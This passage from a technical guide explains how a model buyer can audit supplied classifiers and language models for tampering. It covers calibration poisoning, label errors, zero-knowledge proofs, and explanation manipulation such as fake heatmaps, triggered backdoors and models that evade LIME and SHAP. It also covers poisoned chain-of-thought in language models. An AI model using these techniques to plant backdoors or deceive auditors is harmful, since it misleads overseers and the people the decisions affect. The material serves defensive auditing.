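where $z_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each input adds or removes at most $1/n$. An input whose confidence changes can leave one bin and enter another, so it can move ECE by at most $2/n$. The willows are 100 of the 10,000 test images and can therefore move ECE by at most 2 percentage points. The reported rise is 11.6 points, so at least 9.6 of them must come from other images. On the other four datasets, the rise stays within the corresponding limit.

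The paper does not explain the difference, though its appendix suggests that inputs just outside the target group probably lose some confidence too, because a network's outputs vary smoothly. If this affects only the other trees, it can't account for the whole rise, since all the tree images together are 5% of the test set and could move ECE by at most 10 points. General damage from the extra training is also an unlikely cause, because ECE was only 7.0% when Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack with $\varepsilon = 0$, although the model then mislabelled most willows. An error in the calculation or the reporting is possible.

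ECE is unlikely to rise that much when the target is so small. 100 willows classified with 19% confidence and 92% accuracy would by themselves raise it from 6.6% to about 7.3%, a change that an unlucky random seed could also produce. The poisoning is easier to see in the targeted confidence bin, where the willows dominate because a model with 20 labels makes few ordinary predictions at 19% confidence.

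This works less well with two labels, where the top score can't fall below 50%. The attack on Credit aims for a confidence of 60%, and the model also gives about that confidence to applicants who really are hard to judge. If the attack reaches its target, the gap for the targeted applicants is about 34 points, but the other predictions in the bin reduce the bin's overall gap to 11.

The owner can make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ on CIFAR-100, ECE was 6.8% and the gap in the targeted bin was 12 points. But the model's confidence on willows then overlaps more with its confidence on other images, so a cut-off that withholds answers on willows will also withhold answers on many other images.

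Mirage requires control of the training process, so it is manipulated training rather than data poisoning. Rabanser and colleagues expect that flipping labels or adding noise to the training data could have a similar effect, but would be harder to tune and might lower accuracy. They also prove that an owner who edits the network directly can add neurons that shift the logits by chosen amounts inside a box of inputs and change nothing outside it.

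### When ECE stays the same

Label errors can change a model's confidence even when nobody intends them to. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Intel researchers Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the labels in a set of 2,818 examples with wrong ones, fine-tuned Laya on that set, and tested it on 1,065 other examples with unaltered labels.

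| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (average of four runs) | 86.9 | 7.0 | +6.6 |
| 10% replaced at random | 86.7 | 6.4 | −4.6 |
| 20% replaced at random | 83.5 | 13.1 | −12.3 |
| 40% replaced at random | 78.1 | 24.4 | −24.3 |
| 20% replaced by the most easily confused option | 79.4 | 8.9 | −7.2 |

With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy is within sampling error of the clean value and ECE is slightly better. A buyer who checked only accuracy and ECE would accept the model. But the signed gap has moved by 11.2 points, from clear overconfidence to clear underconfidence.

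ECE is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and the signed gap is the first minus the second. The clean models' ECE therefore consists of 6.8 points of overconfidence and 0.2 of underconfidence, while the model trained with 10% of labels wrong has 0.9 and 5.5. A system that withholds answers below a fixed confidence would probably withhold many more with the model trained on wrong labels.

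A shift toward underconfidence makes sense because about 9.3% of the training labels were replaced in this run. A model that is right 86.7% of the time would agree with labels corrupted at that rate only about 79% of the time. If training matched the model's confidence to those labels, it would be about 8 points underconfident when tested on correct ones. The observed underconfidence was smaller, at 4.6 points.

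Part of the shift may come from the temperature. Laya's training program holds back a tenth of the training examples to fit temperatures, and in these runs the held-back labels were corrupted too. Khan and Misri say that their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of training the model on corrupted labels. An attacker who corrupted only the held-back examples could distort the temperatures without changing any label the model predicts, so the buyer should ask which data the supplier used to fit the temperatures.

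Each row with wrong labels comes from a single run, and the labels were corrupted at random, not by an attacker. The sign changed in all four rows, so chance is unlikely to explain the general pattern, but the exact sizes may not carry over to other models.

Calibration also shifts for reasons other than poisoning. In the same study, training on a subset of 143 examples for 54 passes instead of 4 raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that calibration also depends on network size and weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps a network's weights small. The reference models must therefore match the supplier's training recipe down to details such as the number of passes.

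### Running the test

The buyer should begin with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Plotting the reference models on the same axes shows how far from the diagonal is normal for this kind of model. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so the buyer should print the counts beside the diagram.

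The signed gap is the easiest number to interpret. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $z_i - c_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1 point for a test the size of Khan and Misri's. Since tampering can push the gap either way, the buyer needs an upper and a lower threshold. With ten reference models and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the thresholds are 2.37 standard deviations above and below the average gap, where both the average and the standard deviation are taken across the reference models.

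The largest gap in any bin is the best of the overall measures for detecting an attack like Mirage, but bins with few inputs produce large gaps by chance. At 80% accuracy, a bin of 10 inputs has a standard error of 12.6 points and a bin of 100 has one of 4 points. The buyer should set a minimum bin size before testing and compare each bin with the same bin in the reference models.

ECE has a similar problem because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps that arise by chance can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model is about 90% confident in every prediction, and the tester sorts the predictions by confidence into ten equal bins, the expected ECE depends on the number of test inputs.

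| Test inputs | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 |

An ECE of 7% for a group of 100 people therefore does not indicate a fault, even if ECE over the whole test set is 1%. The buyer should compare ECE values only between tests with the same number of inputs and the same bins. To see how much chance contributes, he can simulate outcomes in which each prediction is right with its stated probability, compute ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. If the measured ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the model is probably miscalibrated.

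A second estimator guards against conclusions that depend on the method. Changing the bins is a weak check, because *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that equal-width bins and bins with equal numbers of predictions gave similar results for question answering. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an estimate of the upward bias in measured calibration error, though it calls its correction for the usual ECE a heuristic. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives confidence intervals for a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

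Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, remove the upward bias in another way. Their method splits the test data into five parts and uses four of them to learn how accuracy depends on confidence. For each input in the fifth part, the learned curve shows whether the model's confidence is probably too high ($s_i = +1$) or too low ($s_i = -1$). Each part takes a turn as the fifth, and the estimate is

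$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(z_i - c_i).$$

The method chooses $s_i$ without using the outcome $c_i$, so chance errors cancel on average. A wrong choice of $s_i$ can only lower the expected result, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error. The same calculation can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

Berta and colleagues compared estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated outcomes so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The default version's typical estimate was 84% of the true error. ECE with equal numbers of predictions per bin was about as accurate overall. Because these two estimates tend to err in opposite directions, a buyer can report both, and the true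 value will often lie between them.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 1% to 3%. Three of their five untampered models, including both image models, exceed 3%, so a fixed limit in that range would reject honest suppliers. Setting the threshold from reference models avoids this.

The comparison is worth making twice, first with the scores as delivered and then after fitting a new temperature to each model on separate data. The first comparison can expose a badly chosen temperature. The second removes differences that affect all predictions alike, making a gap confined to one group easier to see.

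### Testing by group

Computing results by group is the strongest defence against Mirage, because it separates the targeted people's calibration gap from everyone else's. The buyer should compute the signed gap for each group and compare it with the same group's gap in the reference models, starting with the groups the owner might have a motive to exclude.

An auditor who suspects no particular group can search for affected ones. He might train a small decision tree on half of the test inputs to find combinations of features for which accuracy exceeds confidence, then measure the gap for each of those groups on the other half. He needs the second half because a search through many groups will find some with large gaps by chance.

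A group that makes up 1% of the population supplies 100 inputs in a test of 10,000 but only 10 in a test of 1,000. Ten inputs can be enough to detect a strong attack. If the model is 19% confident on ten willow images, it should get about two right, so nine right answers would be very unlikely by chance. With the weaker attack at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, confidence is about 81% and accuracy is 92%. This 11-point gap is smaller than the standard error for ten images, which is about 12 points, but nearly three times the standard error for a hundred.

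A smaller group may not appear in the test. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

When Rabanser and colleagues removed a growing share of the targeted inputs from the reference set, detection became less reliable on every dataset. Even with all the targeted inputs gone, the models were still slightly underconfident, but buyers couldn't count on noticing that. This is one more reason for them to collect the test data themselves.

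Inputs unlike any in the ordinary test set are even harder to cover. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes an earlier data-poisoning attack that makes a model highly confident around a chosen input from outside its normal domain, though the paper mainly studies inputs altered at run time to attack untampered models. A system that relies on low confidence to recognise unfamiliar inputs would accept the chosen input. The buyer can add some unfamiliar inputs to his test and compare the model's confidence on them with that of the reference models, but he is unlikely to include the one the attacker chose.

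### If the supplier won't share the model

A supplier may refuse to hand over the model because its weights are a trade secret. If the supplier computes the model's confidence scores itself, it could raise those for the targeted group before reporting them. Rabanser and colleagues address this with Confidential Guardian, which uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secrets behind it.

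The supplier first commits to one model, so he can't swap it later without detection. He then proves that the scores for each reference input came from that model, that he put each prediction in the correct bin, and that he added up the confidences and correct answers properly. The protocol reveals whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every bin.

The buyer learns only whether the model passed. He gets no reliability diagram, signed gap or group results, so he should agree on the limit for the bins carefully. Most models would fail a limit of a few percentage points, because a bin with 100 inputs can easily show a gap of that size by chance. The buyer could also ask for a separate proof for each group that worries him.

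Rabanser and colleagues measured the cost on a laptop that played both sides, and partly estimated it for images.

| Dataset | Time per input | Data exchanged per input | Whole reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.42 seconds | 2.79 MB | 9,000 inputs: about 1 hour, 25 GB |
| Adult | 0.73 seconds | 4.84 MB | 9,769 inputs: about 2 hours, 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | 4,741 inputs: about 18 days, 6 TB |

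The last column gives the computing time per input multiplied by the size of the reference set. The proof is practical for small models of tabular data. For the face model, a buyer would need more computers or a much smaller reference set, which would leave fewer inputs from each group. Faster hardware and newer proof methods may reduce the computing time.

The proof covers only the committed model on the reference inputs. To catch a later switch to another model, the contract should also require proofs for a random sample of answers in normal use.

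### Language models

A language model that chooses from a fixed list of options can return a score for each one, and the buyer can test it like any other classifier. Free text is harder to test because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) estimates confidence by repeatedly sampling answers to the same question. If 16 of 20 answers mean the same thing, the tester can estimate the model's confidence in that answer at 80%.

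Estimating confidence from few samples adds error. The paper shows that when two answers are nearly tied, the bias in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The bias shrinks faster when one answer clearly leads. The buyer should use the same number of samples for the delivered model and the reference models.

Testers often use another language model to decide which answers are right. Suppose this grader is wrong 5% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence will then appear to be right 86% of the time, which makes it look 4 points overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects ECE for such mistakes by combining several graders, but the result depends on how accurately the tester knows the graders' error rates. Comparing the model with reference models helps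 here too, because the grader's mistakes affect every model's result in much the same way.

None of this protects a model that reads hostile text at run time. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested the model Jev 1.13 on web pages containing planted false conclusions. Its accuracy fell from 94.79% to 36.81%, while its mean confidence was still 83.37%.

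## Testing explanations

Robust accuracy, certified radii and calibration depend only on a model's labels and scores, so a model can pass all three tests and still have misleading explanations. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that his debts decided the case when the model relied on his address. The applicant would then pay off debts without improving his chances of approval, and a regulator would miss the discrimination.

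Explanations of image classifiers usually take the form of heatmaps. In the simplest kind, each pixel's attribution is the size of the gradient at that pixel, which Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, write as

$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late network layer, which gives a coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant.

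LIME and SHAP are common for tabular data and need only the model's scores. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, fits a simple model to the scores they receive, and uses that model's weights as attributions. SHAP replaces some features with values from a background dataset and averages how much the score changes when a feature's true value is restored. Partial dependence, described earlier, summarises the whole model instead of one decision. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with 2,000 more in savings".

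An attacker can make explanations misleading by changing the training data, the model or the background data. Noppel's 2026 dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, also covers changes to individual inputs and to the system around the model. The buyer can rule out many of the system changes by running the explanation software themselves.

### Changing the training data

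A good counterfactual asks as little of the applicant as possible. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, define it as the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\left(h(x+\delta),\, y'\right) + C\,\theta(\delta).$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the decision the applicant wants, and $\ell$ is a penalty for not reaching it. The function $\theta(\delta)$ measures how much the applicant must change, and $C$ sets its weight.

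Suppose a lender's model accepts everyone who earns more than 30,000, and poisoned training data moves the limit to 33,000. An applicant who earns 28,000 now needs a raise of 5,000 to be accepted, instead of 2,000. If 1% of applicants earn between 30,000 and 33,000, accuracy changes by at most 1 percentage point, because everyone else gets the same decision as before.

Artelt and colleagues added examples to the training data to move decision boundaries in this way. They used three datasets (credit applications, diabetes patients and crime rates in US communities), three types of classifier and four ways of computing counterfactuals. The table shows how much the median change needed for recourse grew for the neural networks, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

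| Counterfactual method | Amount of poison (%) | Credit | Diabetes | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training example | 10 | +1.06 | +0.68 | +5.18 |
| DiCE | 10 | +1.93 | +0.66 | +6.65 |
| FACE | 40 | +2.36 | +1.60 | +11.81 |
| Prototypes | 20 | +0.38 | +1.24 | +9.04 |

These are absolute increases in the cost of recourse, so they don't show whether it rose by 5% or doubled. The attack failed in three of the 36 combinations, all with FACE, a method that looks for realistic changes. For example, the cost under FACE fell by 0.91 with a linear classifier on the credit data.

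Clean accuracy fell as the amount of poison grew, but a buyer without reference models may not notice a small drop. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the attack either. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard outlier detectors, and both found a smaller share of the poisoned examples than random guessing would have.

The counterfactuals from a poisoned model are true, so tests of whether an explanation describes the delivered model correctly will find nothing wrong. An applicant who follows such a counterfactual will get the loan, but he has to change more than he should. To detect this attack, the buyer needs reference models trained on trusted data. He should compute counterfactuals from the delivered and reference models for the same rejected applicants, using the same method and the same measure of how much an applicant must change, then compare the medians.

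An auditor should also compare the size of the changes that counterfactual explanations recommend to each group. In another experiment, Artelt and colleagues poisoned the data for only one of two protected groups, such as men or women, and the difference between the groups usually widened. Many of the unpoisoned models already had a considerable difference, so a gap alone is not a sign of poisoning.

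### Changing the model

A supplier can also train a model to produce the explanations the supplier wants. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with a penalty that grew as the heatmaps differed more from a chosen goal. The table gives the results for ResNet50 when they targeted Grad-CAM.

| Goal | Clean accuracy (%) | Heatmaps altered as intended (%) |
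|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.1 | – |
| Highlight the edge of every image | 74.2 | 97.3 |
| Hide the pixels that mattered most | 74.7 | 99.9 |
| Move the centre of the heatmap | 74.7 | 67.3 |
| Swap the heatmaps for "elephant" and "fire engine" | 75.9 | 76.0 and 87.5 |

Heo and colleagues describe the accuracies as about the same, but a buyer with reference models might disagree. An accuracy of 74.7% is about 12 standard deviations below the average of the fifty ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained. But the swapped model's accuracy matches that average exactly, so the buyer would miss it even with this comparison. Heo and colleagues tested the swap on 200 composite images, each containing both objects.

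Their example for a regulator is an income model that uses census data and, according to LRP, relied heavily on race and sex. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was essentially the same, but LRP no longer gave those features much weight.

Other manipulated models give misleading explanations only when a trigger is present. Noppel and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network that was 91.9% accurate and trained it further so that a small white square in the image changed the explanation. In one version, the square made Grad-CAM highlight a square instead of the object. Accuracy was 91.5% on ordinary images and 89.3% on images with the trigger. Another version, 91.7% accurate on ordinary images, also classified every triggered image as a car while the heatmap drew attention elsewhere. They also built models that change the label but keep the original heatmap, which hides the attack from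 an analyst who relies on heatmaps to spot triggers. The checks below are unlikely to find such a model unless the buyer happens to use the trigger.

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create don't resemble real ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2020. Their model discriminates when an input looks real and switches to a harmless rule when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly test the harmless rule, while the discriminatory one is applied to real applicants. The model lost very little accuracy.

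### Changing the background data

A supplier can mislead an auditor without changing the model. Baniecki and colleagues altered only the dataset from which an auditor would compute partial dependence.

A small example shows why this works. Let $a$ be a patient's age in decades above 50, and let $b$ be $+1$ for high blood pressure and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose the model's risk score is $0.5 + 0.05ab$. Partial dependence on age averages this over the dataset, which gives

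$$0.5 + 0.05\,a\,\bar{b},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average of $b$. If 60% of the patients have high blood pressure, $\bar{b}$ is 0.2 and the curve rises by 0.01 per decade. If only 40% do, it falls by 0.01 per decade. The supplier can choose which of the two the auditor sees by altering the blood pressures, without changing anyone's age.

The trick works only if one feature's effect on the model's score depends on another feature. If the score is a sum of separate effects, changing the other features moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Baniecki and colleagues' results fit this. On heart-disease data, the average squared change they could cause in the curve's shape was 2 units for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 451 for a support vector machine and 501 for a neural network.

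With the support vector machine, they made the curve for age slope either upwards or downwards by altering two other variables, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. The average difference between the original and altered distributions was 0.027 in one case and 0.021 in the other, where zero means identical. They suggest an auditor might think such a change insignificant. But if the average includes the ten unaltered variables, the two altered ones must differ by much more, so it's worth comparing variables one at a time.

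Baniecki and colleagues assume the auditor has no access to the original data. Auditors who use their own background data defeat the attack, but those who accept the supplier's data can't detect it by examining the model. The same applies to SHAP, which also uses background data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) makes a similar point about fairness scores, which depend on the sample the auditor receives.

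The background sample must also be large enough. In the blood-pressure example, a random sample of 100 patients would make the curve slope the wrong way about 2% of the time, even with unpoisoned data. With 1,000 patients, this would almost never happen.

### Choosing and checking the method

The buyer should choose the explanation method, its settings and the random seed before seeing any results. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out that a supplier who is free to make these choices can switch methods, adjust the settings, or rerun a randomized method until they like the explanation. Each explanation would still be technically correct.

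One rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset illustrates the problem. One counterfactual algorithm changed only the bank-account entry. A second changed only the figure for other investments, from 0 to 24, and a third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. Another found no counterfactual.

Before using a heatmap method, the buyer should check that its output depends on the model. Adebayo and others introduced the model-randomisation test for this in 2018. The buyer replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputes the heatmaps. If the heatmaps hardly change, the method may be doing little more than tracing the outlines of objects, and its heatmaps would look reasonable for any model, including a damaged one.

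This test can rule out an explanation method, but it can't show that a delivered model is free of manipulation. Grad-CAM passes it, as Heo and colleagues note, yet they manipulated Grad-CAM's heatmaps for almost every image. They also added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50, and neither its accuracy nor its heatmaps revealed the manipulation.

### Stability

An explanation is of little use if it changes completely when someone alters the input slightly and the prediction stays the same. To measure stability, let $T_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions for input $x$. With $F(x)$ again standing for the predicted label, the stability at $x$ is

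$$S(x) = \min_{\delta}\frac{\left|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x+\delta)\right|}{k} \quad\text{for}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\; F(x+\delta)=F(x).$$

Suppose the five most important features are debts, income, age, savings and rent. If the worst small change replaces rent with postcode, four of the five remain, so the stability is 0.8.

The buyer can start by making a hundred random changes to each input. He discards those that alter the label, recomputes the attributions for the rest and records the smallest overlap. As with robust accuracy, random changes can miss the worst case, so he should then search for the changes that disturb the explanation most. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack of this kind that doesn't need the model's weights.

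Gradient explanations are unstable where the model's score has high curvature. In the two models introduced at the beginning, moving the input from 1 to 1.2 lowers model A's gradient by 10% (from 0.197 to 0.178) and the steeper model B's by 77% (from 1.97 to 0.45). A stability test may therefore also detect the high-curvature poisoning described by He and colleagues, though they did not test this.

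Untampered networks can also give unstable explanations. Noppel and colleagues cite research in which tiny changes to an image made an ordinary network's heatmap show a chosen pattern. The buyer should therefore compare the delivered model's stability with that of the reference models, not with an ideal value of 1.

High stability doesn't make an explanation trustworthy. The earlier models A and C use different features whose values are equal throughout the data. For example, model A might use an applicant's income, and model C a neighbourhood score that stands in for ethnicity.

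| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and scores on the data | Same as model C | Same as model A |
| Share of the attribution given to income | 100% | 0% |
| Share given to the neighbourhood score | 0% | 100% |
| Stability of the most important feature | 1 | 1 |
| Label for income 2, neighbourhood score −2 | Yes | No |

Models A and C have opposite attributions, yet both sets are perfectly stable, because no change to the input makes model A use the neighbourhood score or model C use income. A buyer who expected model A and received model C could not tell from the stability scores.

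Both attributions in this example are accurate, but a false explanation can be just as stable. The stability test detects erratic explanations, so it misses those that are consistently misleading. For example, if a manipulated model's heatmap highlights the edge of every image, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment, it will hardly change when a few pixels change.

A better test follows from the last row of the table. The buyer can look for real applicants, or construct plausible ones, whose income and neighbourhood score differ, and see which feature the decision follows. He needs to know or guess which features to separate.

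### Agreement with reference models

If most reference models rely on income and the delivered one relies on the neighbourhood score, comparing their explanations will show it. The buyer computes explanations for the same inputs with the same method and settings, then measures how many of the top $k$ features each pair of models shares. Some overlap arises by chance. For example, two random selections of 10% of an image's pixels have 10% of their pixels in common on average.

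Explanations can also differ between models that haven't been poisoned. If income and the neighbourhood score are identical in the data, a model can give income any weight $w$ and the neighbourhood score $1-w$ without changing its predictions. The value of $w$ after training can depend on the starting weights. A difference between the delivered model and one reference model therefore doesn't prove poisoning.

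Training several reference models partly addresses this objection because it shows how much honestly trained models differ. With 19 reference models and the delivered one, the buyer can compute the average overlap of each of the 20 models with the other 19 and, by the earlier rule, reject the delivered model if its average is the lowest.

If the reference models agree on only a few features, however, a manipulated model may not stand out. The buyer can reduce the disagreement among the reference models by adding up the attributions of closely related features. In the lending example, income and the neighbourhood score would together receive 100% of the attribution in every model. But this would also hide a shift in attribution from one to the other, so he should keep sensitive features and their proxies separate.

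*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) shows why the baseline matters. It studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Some participants recoloured their training images in ways that changed the heatmaps but not the labels. The table shows how closely the shared CIFAR-10 model's Grad-CAM heatmaps matched those of a clean model after 50 rounds of training.

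| Malicious participants (%) | Overlap of the most important pixels (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 66.3 |
| 30 | 41.2 |
| 50 | 35.5 |

The overlap of exactly 100% in the top row suggests that Riya and colleagues compared the clean model with itself, because two separate training runs are unlikely to produce identical heatmaps. Without the overlap between two honest runs, we can't tell how much of the fall to 66.3% comes from the attack. The attack probably has a real effect, because the overlap shrinks as the number of malicious participants grows. Riya and colleagues also claim that accuracy stays above 96%, but the figures in their main results are rates of agreement between predictions, and the clean CIFAR-10 model was only 70.2% accurate.

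Participants in federated learning may also send false summaries of their attributions to distort the combined explanation, an attack that *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) considers. The buyer avoids this by computing explanations himself from the delivered model.

### Removing the important features

If an explanation is right, removing the features it ranks highest should lower the model's score more than removing others. Let $x^{(j)}$ be the input after the buyer has removed the top $j$ features, and let $f_c$ be the score for the predicted label. The average drop over the first $L$ removals is

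$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(f_c(x)-f_c(x^{(j)})\right).$$

Suppose the buyer removes three features in the order given by the explanation, and a score of 0.90 falls to 0.70, 0.50 and then 0.45. The drops from 0.90 are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45, an average of 0.35. If removing features in random order gives an average drop of 0.11, the features identified by the explanation matter. If the random order gives a larger average drop than the explanation's order, the explanation is wrong.

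Heo and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 images with a DenseNet121 that they had fine-tuned to hide the most important pixels from Grad-CAM. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated heatmaps did less damage to the model's predictions than removing them at random. The original model's heatmaps still identified the pixels that mattered to the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the explanations but not which pixels the model relied on. A buyer won't have the original model, but can still run the comparison with random order on the delivered one.

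How the buyer removes features affects the result. A grey patch over part of a photograph is unusual, and a model may react to the patch instead of the missing pixels. Trying several replacements, such as a blur and the image's average colour, makes the result more reliable. Running the same test on the reference models shows how large the drop normally is.

For tabular data, the buyer should use replacement values that keep the row realistic, because a model like the one Slack and colleagues built does not discriminate on rows that look artificial. To test for racial discrimination, he could change only the race entry for real applicants and count how many decisions change. These rows will often be realistic enough to trigger the model's discriminatory rule. If decisions change while SHAP gives race almost no weight, the explanation is misleading. A model that discriminates using features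 closely related to race would pass this test, so he should repeat it with those features.

The removal test can't distinguish models A and C, because each explanation identifies the feature its model uses. It also can't detect the harder recourse that Artelt and colleagues describe. Both cases require comparison with reference models.

### Repeating the explanation with another method

A supplier who manipulates one explanation method may leave others unaffected. Heo and colleagues trained ResNet50 so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps would highlight the edges of images. This worked for 97.3% of the Grad-CAM heatmaps, but only 0.8% of the LRP heatmaps and none of the gradient heatmaps highlighted the edges. With DenseNet121, the same manipulation also altered 92.1% of the gradient heatmaps. Targeting LRP in ResNet50 altered 83.2% of the LRP heatmaps, 81.1% of the gradient heatmaps and 42.1% of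 the Grad-CAM heatmaps. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that neither is misleading, particularly if both use gradients.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, is harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues changed its heatmaps convincingly only when the model lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five highest scores), so an accuracy test would expose such a model.

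Recent work has looked for methods that resist the attack on LIME and SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the attack on criminal-justice data and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP revealed the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests another method on a model built to deceive SHAP. SHAP ranked race first in 4.0% of explanations and an irrelevant, made-up feature first in 87.0%, while the new method ranked race first in 90.5%. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a quality score for explanations, called AXE. In a reproduction of the attack, AXE always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones.

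These results concern a known attack, and a supplier who knows which explanation method the buyer will use can try to design a model to defeat it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites work showing that no detection strategy can completely eliminate explanations that make an unfair model look fair. The direct test of changing race and counting decisions is therefore valuable, because it doesn't rely on an explanation method.

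Explanation methods can also disagree when nobody has manipulated them or the model, because they measure different things. One version of SHAP fills in a missing feature at random from the background data. Applied to model A, it gives income all the credit. Another version uses only values consistent with the features already known. Income and the neighbourhood score are always equal in the data, so each determines the other, and this version gives each half the credit. A buyer who saw both results might suspect manipulation, even though the model has not been tampered with and both calculations are correct.

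The reference models provide a baseline here too. If Grad-CAM and LRP share 40% of their top pixels on the reference models but 5% on the delivered one, the difference needs to be investigated. If they share about 40% on both, that much disagreement is normal for this kind of model.

### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often read it as an explanation. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that alters the reasoning in some training examples but keeps their questions and correct final answers. Training on these examples changes the model's behaviour on other tasks chosen by the attacker. A supplier who checks only the answers in the training data will find no errors.

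*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports an attack on a model's reasoning alone, and in most cases the poisoned reasoning did not carry over to the answer. The attack failed in those cases, but the result is still a problem for a buyer who treats the reasoning as an explanation, because it shows that a model can give an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning it wrote. *BadThink* (2025) describes a model that writes needlessly long reasoning when a trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally, so the effect would show up in the running costs.

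The buyer can adapt the removal test to written reasoning. He deletes a step or inserts an error, has the model continue from the altered text, and records how often the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the written reasoning probably has little influence on it. Some questions are so easy that the model doesn't need to reason about them, so he should use difficult ones and run the same test on the reference models. To test stability, he can reword each question without changing its meaning and check whether the model gives the same reasons, though consistent reasons may still be the wrong ones, as with models A and C.

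## What a failed check and a passed check each show

A failed check shows that the model has a defect, but not what caused it. Ordinary mistakes and engineering choices can produce every defect described so far.

### Innocent causes

The table lists the likeliest innocent causes. Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as noisy or cropped ones.

| Failed check | Possible innocent causes |
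|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Random label errors, training for too long, coarse labels, missing augmentation |
| Certified radii | No noisy images in training, a watermark on one class of images |
| Calibration | Compression, fine-tuning for too many passes, a temperature fitted to the wrong data, test inputs unlike the training data |
| Explanations | Compression, interchangeable features, an unlucky seed |

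Training time matters because a network usually fits mislabelled examples last. In a two-class experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the network had learned a fairly good boundary after 20 iterations. It was much harder to fool then than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted the wrong labels too. They also found that coarse labels make a network more fragile. They trained one network on the 100 detailed categories of CIFAR-100 and merged its answers into broad categories. It was more robust than a network trained directly on the broad categories. A supplier's model might therefore be fragile because the annotators used coarse labels, such as "tree" instead of "oak".

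Compression deserves particular attention because suppliers often use it to make a model cheaper to run. Pruning removes parts of a network, and quantisation stores its weights with fewer digits. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, pruned five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to 16 attention layers, which combine information from different words, starting with the least important. After each step they measured accuracy, calibration and explanations on eight datasets. They tested the explanations with a version of the removal test on the words that LIME ranked highest. The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no questions.

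| Attention layers removed | Accuracy (%) | Average fall in score |
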